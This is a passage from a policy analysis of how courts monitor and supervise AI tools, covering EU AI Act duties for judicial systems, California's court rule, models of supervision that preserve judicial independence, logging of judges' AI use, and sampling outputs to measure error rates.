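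Much of the work of monitoring depends on the number of systems, not the number of judges. Suppose that testing, measuring and documenting one system takes 200 hours a year. That is two hours per judge in a court with 100 judges, but 40 hours per judge, or a full working week, in a court with five. A judicial lead who spends one day a week on technology uses 0.2% of the larger court's judicial time and 4% of the smaller one's.

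Specialists are also hard to find. In Brazil, courts named a lack of specialised staff as a main challenge in 49 of the 157 projects and budget limits in 33. Courts can lose knowledge when staff leave. In 33 projects, few or none of the current team had been there when the project was conceived, and 31 projects had no formal documentation. In a small court, monitoring could end if one technician left.

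Small courts should share tools and monitoring. A central service such as Court Services Victoria could test a transcription system once for every court that uses it, keep the logs in one format and pay for the audits. It would also see more cases, so it could detect a rare error that a court with a few hundred cases a year would mistake for chance. The risk is that every court relies on the central service, which never tests local conditions such as a regional accent or an unusual type of case.

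Responsibility can also become unclear when courts share AI systems. Brazil's resolution requires the court that develops or contracts for a system to assess its impacts, but 11 of the surveyed projects began in one court and were adapted by another. The adapting court may have changed the instructions, connected a different database or used the tool for new tasks, and the original developer might not know. A written agreement should state which court tests these changes.

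For its share of the monitoring, a small court needs only a named person to receive fault reports, a yearly check of a sample of its own cases, and the ability to stop using the tool without central approval. If it cannot manage that, it should use only tools whose mistakes staff can easily see and correct, or use none.

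## What does the law require once a system is in use?

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for courts that use AI, but most of them do not apply yet. These duties cover tools that draft judgments or match precedents to the facts of a case, but not ordinary transcription. They start on 2 December 2027, though for many tools already in use by then, they may not start until August 2030. California already has a binding rule on generative AI in its courts, but it does not cover the work of deciding cases.

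### Which court systems are high-risk

The Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Point 8(a) of its Annex III covers systems meant to help judges and other judicial authorities research and interpret the facts or the law, or apply the law to a particular case. Article 6(3) then exempts some of these systems, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, or prepare for an assessment. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies these tests to typical court tools:

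| System | Class | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or their reasoning, including in small claims | High-risk | Helps to research the law and apply it to the facts |
| Analyses the facts, then suggests precedents and how they apply | High-risk | Assists in the core judicial task |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | Narrow procedural or preparatory task |
| Searches and summarises published case law | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
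| Improves the style of a judge's draft | Exempt | Improves finished human work |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) | Records speech without analysing it |
| Assigns cases by specialisation, workload and holidays | Outside point 8(a) | Administrative task |
| Removes names from judgments | Outside point 8(a) | Administrative task |

Adding a small feature can make an exempt tool high-risk. If the tool that sorts claims also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it loses its exemption, even if court staff review each recommendation. A case assignment system may become high-risk if it also assesses whether the court has jurisdiction. Providers cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a tool into harmless parts, because the Commission looks at the combined system. A tool for repetitive cases that groups the facts, finds similar decisions and proposes text is therefore high-risk,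 although a tool that only groups the facts could be exempt.

A judge's review lowers the risk class of a drafting tool in Brazil, but not under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, because the draft is so close to the decision. The Commission's rule is better because reviewers miss many errors. But the timing of the draft matters, so the headnotes that MARIA writes after a judgment would probably fall outside point 8(a), like the plain-language summaries that the Commission excludes, even though lawyers cite headnotes.

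After a judge has drafted a decision, a tool may compare it with the case file and list factual questions that the draft does not address. The tool is exempt from the high-risk duties as long as it does not suggest the answers. It could improve output review because it targets omissions, which human reviewers find hardest to spot.

These classifications are not final. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities will probably follow the Commission.

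### The faulty transcript

The European Commission places transcription tools outside point 8(a) because turning speech into text is not meant to interpret anything. It acknowledges, however, that transcription mistakes may affect fundamental rights. If a witness says "I did not see him" and the tool drops the "not", the transcript goes into the case file, where the trial judge and later the appeal judges read the opposite of what the witness said.

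That is a fair reading of the Act, but it means the provider has no duty under the Act to monitor the tool's errors after sale. The court does not have to assign trained overseers, keep logs or suspend a faulty tool, and nobody has to report incidents. This could change if an AI system then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

A drafting tool that reads the transcript is high-risk, and the court must ensure that the input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. But a transcript with one missing word is still relevant, so this duty may not cover the mistake. A court should therefore apply the high-risk duties to transcription voluntarily and write the provider's share of them into the contract.

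The Act now makes it easier to check whether a transcription tool mistranscribes the speech of one ethnic group. The new Article 4a allows a court, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. It does not require the court to do so. The court may use such data only if other data would not be good enough for the test, and it must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. No other party may have access to the data, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor.

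### A drafting tool before its first case

Suppose a company launches a tool in January 2028 for drafting small-claims judgments, and a court wants to use it. The court must first check that the tool is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it isn't.

The court must also assess how the tool could affect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what this assessment has to cover:

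- how the court will use the tool;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- what specific harm it could do to them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the court will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

For small claims, the affected groups would include people without a lawyer, who are less likely to notice that a draft omits their best argument. The last item is especially useful because it requires the court to plan for a failure. The Dutch probation service had no such plan when it learned that OxRec was faulty.

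The court sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, although Article 74(8) has special rules on who may supervise courts. The court may also reuse parts of the data protection assessment required by other EU law. This saves work, but an assessment focused on personal data could easily miss the risk that the tool applies the wrong deadline for bringing a claim.

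A European court's duty to assess an AI system applies to the first use. After that, the court has to update the assessment only if it considers that something in it has changed. A court that does not measure its tool's performance may miss drift and so see no reason for an update. Brazil's rules instead treat the assessment of a high-risk system as a continuing process.

### Human oversight in daily use

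The company must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires that the people overseeing the tool be able to understand its limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For a drafting tool, a judge must be able to discard any draft, and someone at the court should be able to switch the tool off for every judge at once.

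The company can build safeguards into the tool or specify measures for the court to carry out. For example, it could link every quotation to its source, or it could instruct judges to check all quotations. An instruction is cheaper for the company but leaves most of the work to busy judges. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the risk, so an instruction alone should rarely be enough for a tool that drafts judgments. The court should agree with the company on the measures before it signs the contract.

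The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the court's own duties. It requires overseers to have authority and support as well as training. For example, a trained clerk who cannot stop the tool lacks authority. Support is inadequate if a judge has to review 40 drafts in one morning. The article does not require the overseer to be the judge in the case, so the court can share the task between judges and technical staff.

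The court must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist in decisions about them. In Brazil, by contrast, judges may choose whether to mention such assistance. The EU duty covers natural persons, so a company involved in a case might not receive notice. Article 26 does not specify how detailed the notice must be, and the parties would learn little about what the tool did in their case from a general sentence on a summons.

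### Monitoring and logs

The court must monitor the tool according to the company's instructions and pass relevant information to the company. The company must also run its own monitoring under Article 72, which requires it to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*). These data may come from deployers or other sources.

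Under this division of labour, the court may look only for the faults the instructions mention, while the company waits for the court to report problems. If the instructions do not mention changes in the law, both could miss a draft that relies on a repealed statute. The contract should therefore state who tests for which faults, and how often.

The provider must set out its monitoring in a written plan. The Commission could originally prescribe a binding template for this plan. The EU has since replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. Plans will fit individual products better, but courts will find it harder to compare them across companies.

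The court must keep the tool's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for most court cases. The Georgia divorce order that relied on invented cases stood for at least eleven months, and OxRec's swapped formulas went uncorrected for about seven years. A court should keep its logs at least until the parties can no longer appeal, and preferably for as long as someone could still ask to reopen the judgment. Data protection law limits how long the court may keep personal data, so it may have to remove some details before storing the logs for that long. The duty covers only logs under the court's control, so if the company runs the tool on its own servers, the court needs a contractual right to the logs.

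### When the tool goes wrong

On 1 June 2028, a clerk notices that the tool still applies a three-year deadline to certain claims, although the legislature has extended it to five. Some drafts therefore dismiss valid claims. If the court has reason to think that normal use of the tool may endanger fundamental rights, it must inform the company and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use.

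Article 26 has no exception for courts that have not prepared to work without the system. If Article 26 had applied to the Dutch probation service, the delay in pausing OxRec would have been hard to justify.

The court must then ask whether the fault is also a "serious incident". The definition in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The last category is usually the relevant one for courts. It can include discrimination, which Brazil's definition of an adverse event does not mention. Many small claims involve only national law, and it may be unclear which duty under EU law a wrongly dismissed claim has breached, but a cautious court would report the fault anyway.

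If the fault is a serious incident, the court must immediately inform the company, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for the company's own report:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
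| Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The company must report as soon as it establishes a link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the deadline is counted from the clerk's discovery on 1 June, the last day to report is 16 June. If the same tool has harmed people in several EU countries, the incident may count as a widespread infringement, and the company would have only two days. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, an option that Brazil's 72-hour rule does not mention.

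If the court cannot reach the company, it has to take over the reporting. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance treats a company as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft only came out on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

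After reporting, the company must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the tool in a way that could hide the cause. This matters for language models because a developer can rewrite the tool's fixed instructions in minutes, and without a copy of the old ones nobody could reproduce the faulty drafts. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

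Articles 26 and 73 do not require the court to review claims it has already dismissed, or require anyone to tell the claimants about the fault. The Act has separate provisions on complaints and explanations for affected people, and EU whistleblower law protects staff who report breaches. However, a person who does not know about the fault has no reason to complain. The court should use its logs to find the affected cases and inform the parties while they can still appeal.

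### When the court is the provider

A European court that built its own drafting tool would have the duties of both provider and deployer, even if it never sold the tool. It would have to design the tool for oversight, monitor its performance and report serious incidents, and any notice from deployer to provider would stay within the court.

Under Article 25, a court also becomes a provider, perhaps without meaning to, if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a court might buy a general office chatbot and set it up to draft judgments. The original provider must normally supply the court with technical documentation, explain known weaknesses and give access for tests, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A clause in the terms of use could therefore leave the court without much of the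 information it needs to fulfil its duties as a provider.

A court is in a better position if it builds its tool on an outside supplier's model, as Brazil's Supreme Federal Court did with Google's Gemini. The court and the supplier must then agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the court needs to comply. A European court could use this duty to get advance notice of new model versions. Some suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

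### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The new date for systems listed in Annex III, including judicial ones, is 2 December 2027. The EU said the delay was needed mainly because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

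Articles 14, 26 and 27 are in the postponed part of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are also postponed, so courts and companies will probably not have to comply with Articles 72 and 73 before December 2027 either. The 2027 deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans fits this reading.

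If a system is already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities, which should include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exception covers a type of system, not just individual copies, so a court that buys a drafting tool in 2029 could still benefit if another customer had the same tool before 2 December 2027 and the design has not changed.

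This gives courts and companies a reason to launch tools before the deadline. It also matters what counts as "significant". If replacing the language model behind a drafting tool does not count, the tool could have a different model every year until 2030 without coming under the high-risk duties.

### What binds European courts until then

The Act's chapters on general provisions and prohibited practices have applied since 2 February 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. One prohibited practice is using only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban probably would not cover OxRec, because it also uses factors such as criminal history and because a probation officer makes the final assessment.

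Courts must also support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Before the Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, courts had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. A short course with no test might be enough to comply, although it would not show whether judges can spot a false citation.

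A court that provides its own generative tool may also have a provider's duty to mark AI-generated text, images and sound so that other software can recognise them. Exceptions include standard editing assistance. Tools already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking does not show whether AI-generated text is correct.

Data protection law, national procedure and judges' professional duties still apply. But until December 2027, the Act does not require a European court to monitor its drafting tool, keep its logs or suspend it when it fails. Courts that already use such tools should introduce all three measures now, which they can do under their own authority.

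### California's rule and its exception for judging

In the United States, court systems can bind their own courts through rules. California's Rule 10.430 took effect on 1 September 2025. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025), courts can prohibit generative AI, but any court that does not had to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. Courts can write their own policy or use a model version.

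The policy must forbid staff from entering confidential information into public AI systems. It must also require them to take reasonable steps to check AI material for accuracy and correct any errors. If a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, the court has to label it, explain how it used AI and name the system, according to the rule's official text (Judicial Council of California, 2025). Because this duty applies only to works that are entirely AI output, a clerk who rewrites one paragraph of an AI-generated leaflet may no longer have to label it.

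The rule covers everything court staff do with generative AI, but covers judges only outside their "adjudicative role". For deciding cases, a separate document, Standard 10.80, offers judges guidelines instead. It suggests, for example, that they consider whether to disclose AI-generated content they provide to the public. ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* reports that the task force behind both documents did not define the adjudicative role because it thought judges were best placed to decide what the role includes.

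California and the EU therefore apply their strictest rules to almost opposite uses of AI. The AI Act is strictest where AI comes closest to the decision, and it leaves most administrative tools alone. California has binding rules for administrative work but only guidelines for judging. Its approach protects judicial independence, but it is weakest where an error can do the most damage. Oddly, a clerk who uses AI to research a judgment has to follow the court's policy, while a judge in the same chambers who does the same research has only the guidelines.

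The Californian rule also requires much less once a system is in use. It regulates how people use generative AI, but it does not require courts to measure a system's errors, keep logs or report incidents. It does not cover risk scores produced without generative AI. Its main advantages are that it already applies and that a small court can follow it without technical staff.

### Sanctions against a public court

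Under Article 99 of the AI Act, each EU country sets its own penalties, which can include fines, warnings and other measures. These penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. For breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Act does not list the Article 27 impact assessment among the duties subject to this maximum, so any penalty for skipping it depends on national law.

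Public courts might face no fines, because Article 99(8) lets each country decide to what extent authorities can fine its public bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). If courts in two countries ignored the same fault in the same tool, one might pay a fine while the other received a warning. The maximum fines for the EU's own institutions are €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches, according to the law firm CMS.

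Even where fines are possible, they are a poor way to discipline a court. The money comes from the public budget, and a court that has to pay may have less left for the staff who monitor its systems. An order to correct or stop using a faulty tool would protect the parties more directly. Fines make more sense against the companies that supply courts. The Digital Omnibus added a fine that could help courts in particular. It applies to suppliers that fail to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and assistance that Article 25 requires.

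The Act does not invalidate a judgment when the court has breached its duties as a deployer. National procedure determines whether a party can have the judgment overturned. A European appeal court could follow the highest court of Chubut and require proof that the breach caused concrete harm. The logs would then be among the most important evidence, and a court that deleted them after six months might have complied with the Act but left the party unable to prove the harm.

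## Who may supervise a court's AI without threatening judicial independence?

An outside regulator can test an AI product and give orders to its supplier with little risk to judicial independence. Only a supervisor within the judiciary should review how a judge used the product in a particular case. EU law allows this division but does not state it explicitly. As of June 2026, most member states had not finished naming the authorities that will enforce the AI Act.

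### Outside influence or no outside check

Suppose a government agency supervises a tool that drafts asylum judgments. The agency finds that the tool misquotes the statute in 8% of test cases and orders the supplier to fix it. This order doesn't threaten judicial independence. Later, the agency decides that the drafts are too generous to applicants and orders new instructions for the tool. The government, which is a party to these cases, would now influence the first text the judge reads. Even the power to switch off the tool could be used to pressure a court that has thousands of pending cases and depends on it.

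If the judiciary alone supervises its AI, it avoids this danger but has no outside check. The people who chose the tool would also decide whether it works well enough, and they may not want to admit an expensive mistake. Parties who suspect a fault would have to complain to the institution that is deciding their case.

### Article 74(8) of the AI Act

Article 74(8) covers the high-risk systems that help judges with the facts and the law. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, each member state must choose either its data protection authority or another authority to supervise them, and any other authority must meet the conditions EU law sets for data protection supervisors in criminal justice. These conditions include complete independence, so a ministry does not qualify.

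The authority's work must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or otherwise interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity. This limits how the authority may use its powers but does not remove courts from its remit. Article 74(9), which makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for AI in the EU's own institutions, goes further and excludes the Court of Justice when it acts in its judicial capacity.

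The authority can require providers to hand over their documentation and the data they used to train and test a system. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have not settled the question. Inspectors can therefore learn a great deal without asking a judge for anything when a company supplies the tool, but they have to request this material from the court if the court built the tool itself.

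The European Union's AI Office in Brussels may supervise some products. The Digital Omnibus gave it sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. A court that only uses such a system remains under national supervision.

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had designated both types of authority the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Hungary has named its enterprise minister as market surveillance authority, and a Slovak draft law gives the justice ministry a role in its sector. Neither should be able to supervise judicial AI, because a minister cannot meet the independence condition in Article 74(8).

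### The journalist's copies

The same conflict has existed for longer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 55(3) bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process personal data when they act in their judicial capacity.

The leading case began at a hearing of the Dutch Council of State on 30 October 2018. A journalist approached a party and the party's representative, who noticed that the journalist had papers from their file, including the representative's address and the party's national identification number. The court's communication department gave reporters such copies for the day and destroyed them afterwards. The two asked the Dutch data protection authority to intervene, but it replied that it had no power to do so.

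The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the authority in *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), case C-245/20. It held that a court's judicial capacity extends beyond handling individual cases and includes deciding what to give reporters about a case. This rules out outside supervision wherever it could influence judges' independence or decisions, even indirectly.

The Court added that the GDPR rules out only external supervision, and the regulation's preamble suggests bodies within the judiciary instead. In the Dutch case, the complaint went to a commission that advises the administrative courts on data protection. The commission forwarded it to the president of the division that had supplied the papers. The president had already confirmed the practice in a letter and treated the complaint as one about that letter, and so decided a complaint about their own conduct.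 The complaint did lead to a new policy on access to files, which the president issued after consulting the commission.

### Is a drafting tool judicial or administrative?

In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (2022), Custers, Louis and colleagues studied 30 European countries in 2020, before the Court's ruling. In 18 of them, data protection authorities appeared to supervise a court's administrative work but not its judicial work. Some other countries treated everything a court does as judicial, which can leave even its personnel files without a supervisor.

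The line between judicial and administrative work is not obvious. Luxembourg counts the list of pending cases as judicial, but job applications and parking badges as administrative. The data protection authority of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asks whether the processing is meant to advance a specific judicial decision.

A drafting tool passes that test because each draft is meant for a specific decision. If choosing papers for a journalist is judicial, preparing the text of a judgment surely is too. A tool can also steer a judge without proposing an outcome. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, warns that a summary which plays down some evidence may lead the judge to disregard it. She considers it extremely difficult to draw the line between assisting a judge and interfering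 in the decision.

On the other hand, a court buys and configures the tool before any case reaches it, and a fault such as an outdated deadline is the same for every judge. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (Castan, Grant and Walker, 2024) treats setting a court's AI policy as an administrative function. This classification matters in Victoria because the state's human rights charter binds courts in their administrative work, while the state's privacy principles do not apply to their judicial functions.

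The AI Act provides another argument for outside supervision. Drafting tools are high-risk because they assist with judicial work. If this role also exempted them from outside supervision, the authority designated under Article 74(8) would have very little to supervise. The Court of Justice also based its broad reading of "judicial capacity" on the context of the GDPR, so it could read the same words more narrowly in the AI Act.

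These arguments conflict less if the line runs between different acts of supervision rather than between different tools:

| Act of supervision | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Examining the supplier's documents and test results | Outside regulator |
| Running the tool on invented case files | Outside regulator or auditor |
| Ordering the supplier to correct misquoted statutes | Outside regulator |
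| Investigating a complaint about the tool's use in a case | Supervisor within the judiciary |
| Deciding whether the judgment was right | Appeal court |
| Telling the supplier which side the drafts should favour | Nobody |

Whether a regulator may suspend an AI tool is a harder question. An order that applies to every judge does not tell any of them how to decide a case, and a tool that invents precedents may threaten fair trials more than the order does. But a suspension may force the court to postpone hearings. The regulator should therefore publish its technical reasons, direct the order at the supplier where possible, and accept quick review by a court that does not use the tool.

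Even a clearly administrative tool can affect judicial independence. According to Satterthwaite, Poland's case allocation system gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw and other judges few or none. The authorities have not published the system's source code, and a Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice about the system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, ordinary allocation tools are not high-risk, so the AI Act's supervisor would have little power over them.

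### An outside regulator

An outside body can find errors that the users of a system miss. The Dutch justice inspectorate found the swapped formulas in OxRec, which the probation service had missed for about seven years. The inspectorate examined the probation service, which advises the courts, but it did not examine the courts themselves or study how much weight judges gave the scores. Outside regulators should limit their supervision in roughly the same way.

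Germany's draft law would give market surveillance under the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency, according to the Future of Life Institute. The agency mainly regulates networks such as telecommunications and energy. Such a regulator has engineers and experience with companies, and it can compare a court's supplier with suppliers in other fields. However, its staff know less about law and may mistake a sound legal argument for an error. No outside regulator appears to have published an inspection of a court's own drafting tool, which is unsurprising because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

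### A judicial council

Spain plans to give its judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, part of the job of supervising AI in the justice system. The council asked for the role on 31 October 2024 to protect judicial independence, according to the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026). The government accepted the request in its draft law of March 2025. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) said the council would monitor prohibited AI systems in the field of justice. For high-risk uses outside product law, the country's AI agency, its data protection agency and the council would each supervise different fields, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026). The bill was still before parliament in June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

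A judicial council understands the courts and can speak to judges as part of the same branch. But Spain's council also makes senior appointments and disciplines judges. If it could see how often each judge rejects an AI draft, a judge hoping for promotion might reject fewer drafts. The council should therefore keep its AI supervisors separate from the staff who handle careers and discipline.

A judicial council can protect judicial independence only if it is itself independent. In *Reczkowicz v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's council lacked sufficient guarantees of independence from parliament and the government. A politically independent council may still lack an outside view. Brazil's national committee includes lawyers and civil society representatives, but only the members from the judiciary can vote.

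### A special supervisor within the judiciary

Several European judiciaries already have their own supervisors for personal data, which could serve as models for AI. Custers and colleagues describe these arrangements for data that courts process in their judicial capacity:

| Judiciary | Supervisor in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | A judge assigned by the Chief Justice |
| Bulgaria | The inspectorate attached to the Supreme Judicial Council |
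| Denmark | The court concerned, with an appeal to a higher court |
| Court of Justice of the EU | An internal mechanism created in 2019 |
| Lithuania | No specific supervisor; disciplinary and ethics bodies can look into cases |

Ireland's arrangement is probably the easiest to extend to AI, because one named judge can look into a complaint without sending case files outside the judiciary. That judge would need technical staff and a budget. Denmark's right of appeal is also worth copying, because it gives the complainant a second decision from people who did not choose the tool. Lithuania shows the risk of excluding the outside authority without replacing it.

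In Denmark, a law in force since August 2025 also makes the Court Administration, which runs the courts' shared services, a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. According to the law firm Horten's *New bill on designation of national competent authorities*, the bill gave it power over certain prohibited AI systems, and only when courts are not acting in their judicial capacity. It could carry out unannounced inspections and issue temporary bans within that remit, which would not cover a tool that drafts judgments. The Court Administration also manages the courts' technology, so it may have to inspect systems it bought.

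### An independent auditor who reports to the court

An auditor can contribute technical skill without holding any power over judges. The nearest example is the Audit and Risk Committee of Victoria's Courts Council. Its members are Council representatives, judges and an independent information technology specialist, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The committee reviews risk profiles and monitors a shared register of digital risks. This falls well short of an independent audit, because only one member comes from outside the institution under review, and reading a risk register doesn't test whether a tool works properly.

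An auditor whom the court pays may soften the findings, and the court may ignore them. The court could reduce both risks by appointing the auditor for a fixed term, publishing a summary of each report and answering every recommendation in writing.

Combining these models would work better than using any one alone. The regulator would examine high-risk products and their suppliers, and a special supervisor would handle complaints about the use of these products in cases. The auditor would be most useful for tools such as transcription, which the AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover.

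### Should judges decide which tools to use?

In nonbinding recommendations to the UN General Assembly in July 2025, Satterthwaite said that judges should decide whether judicial systems use AI and which tools they use. One of her main reasons is that governments may try to capture the courts through the tools. Judges from many countries told her they worried that AI could limit their independence and their ability to check government power. She also warns that a few companies dominate the market, and that their trade secrets can prevent a court from assessing the risk of errors and bias.

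Satterthwaite says judges should consult technologists, lawyers and the public when making these choices, and run pilots before wider use. She also says key information about the tools should be public, so that people can challenge them in court and civil society can oversee them. However, her recommendations do not give any outside body the continuing task of inspecting the tools.

Little published criticism addresses her position directly, but work on court governance raises several objections. One is that judges lack the necessary expertise. The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites her recommendation and agrees that judges must take part, but it also wants technical, legal and policy specialists involved. Representatives of Victoria's Judicial College told the Commission that courts' normal governance was unlikely to be well equipped for AI.

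A bad tool also mostly harms people other than judges. It may save a judge hours but cause a party to lose a valid claim. Castan and colleagues want courts to design their use of AI together with the people it affects, including First Nations people and people with disabilities. They also call for audits and meaningful oversight rather than a "tick-box" exercise.

It also matters which judges decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes judicial independence as freedom from any hierarchical constraint, which protects judges from their superiors as well as from the government. If a chief justice made a drafting tool compulsory, the judiciary would formally have made the decision, but most judges would have had no choice.

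Satterthwaite is right that no ministry or company should impose an AI tool on judges. Judges should be able to refuse one, both as a body and individually. But that does not require letting them keep a tool that has failed an independent test, and the final decision on whether to keep it should not be theirs.

### What logs reveal about judges

Supervisors need logs of how judges use AI, but these logs can reveal a judge's thinking on a case. To identify the cases a fault may have affected, supervisors usually need to know only which version of a tool a judge used, in which case and on what date. Logs that include the text of the judge's prompts reveal much more. If a judge asks on Monday for reasons to dismiss a claim and on Thursday for reasons to uphold it, the log shows the judge's changing view of an undecided case. In a court where several judges deliberate in secret, the log may also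 show who disagreed.

More people may have access to this record than judges expect. The supplier may store it on its own servers. In New Zealand, the justice ministry provides the courts' IT, and in most Australian jurisdictions outside Victoria, government departments house the courts' administrative services, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The government is a party to many cases, so its staff should not have access to the prompts, even if they maintain the servers.

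Court leaders could also use logs to rank judges. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concerns that judges may face reprisals for departing from AI recommendations, and that court administrations may use their software to impose efficiency targets. She reports that AI tools in China monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which encourages judges to conform to the tools' output. Such monitoring undermines the review of AI output. Judges who distrust the official log may also switch to private chatbots.

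### Protecting deliberation without hiding misconduct

Reporting figures for groups instead of individual judges is the simplest safeguard, but it fails in small groups. Suppose two judges handle equal numbers of drafts, and their court reports that they rejected 20% on average. A judge who rejected 30% can work out that the other rejected 10%. Reports should cover larger groups, perhaps at least ten judges, and small courts should pool their figures.

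Courts should also store the basic usage record separately from the prompts and outputs. Technical staff could use the usage record to trace faults, while the prompts and outputs stayed sealed unless the judge agreed to share them or the special supervisor approved a specific request. The system should record every access. A judge who attaches a prompt to a fault report should have the same protection, or few judges will attach one.

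The strictest safeguard is a ban on using logs to evaluate or discipline judges. France adopted a related rule for published decisions in 2019, when, according to Satterthwaite, it became the first country to outlaw analytics that predict how individual judges will rule. Such bans protect judges from pressure and stop wealthy litigants from choosing the most favourable court. They can also hide bias, because researchers can find differences between judges only by comparing them. Such differences accounted for part of the racial gap that Albright found in Kentucky's bail decisions. Courts could allow this research if judges were identified only by coded names.

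A complete ban on disciplinary use would also protect a judge who signs drafts without reading them or pastes sealed files into a public chatbot. In the Colombian case, the draft conviction was discovered only because someone had left it in the case file. The ban could protect a judge who concealed such a draft more carefully.

Courts should never allow logs to be used for performance ranking or general searches. A narrow exception makes sense for discipline. If other evidence points to serious misconduct, a judge from another court could authorise access to the relevant entries once the case is over. A party who appeals needs an answer sooner, so the special supervisor could read the entries in private and disclose only what bears on the alleged fault, such as a false quotation that the judge copied from the tool's output. This would give the party some chance of meeting a requirement like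 Chubut's, but the court would have to keep the sealed text for longer, which prolongs the risk of a leak.

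## What should be measured while a system is running?

A court needs to know how often its AI system makes errors that could affect a case, and how many of these errors reviewers miss. It can estimate both by having experts check a random sample of outputs. Justice agencies tend to publish figures that are easier to collect. For example, Britain's Ministry of Justice regularly reports on Justice Transcribe, a tool that transcribes and summarises probation meetings. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026), these reports cover the number of meetings and the estimated time saved, but not accuracy.

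### What to log

Nobody can draw a random sample without a complete list to draw from. The log therefore needs an entry for every output, including those the judge discarded. Each entry should contain:

- the case number, the type of case and the date;
- the task, such as summarising or translating;
- the versions of the tool, the underlying language model and the fixed instructions;
- whether the user accepted, edited or discarded the output;
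- how long the user had the output open before approving it.

The court should also keep the original output next to the version that went into the case file, since experts need to compare them. These texts belong in the sealed part of the log. The supervisor who controls access could approve the sampling in advance and limit it to closed cases.

### Checking 400 summaries out of 20,000

Suppose a tool writes 20,000 case summaries a year. Judges first define a material error, with examples showing that a wrong filing deadline counts but a clumsy sentence doesn't. A computer then picks 400 summaries at random, and experts compare each one with the case file. They find material errors in 8 of them.

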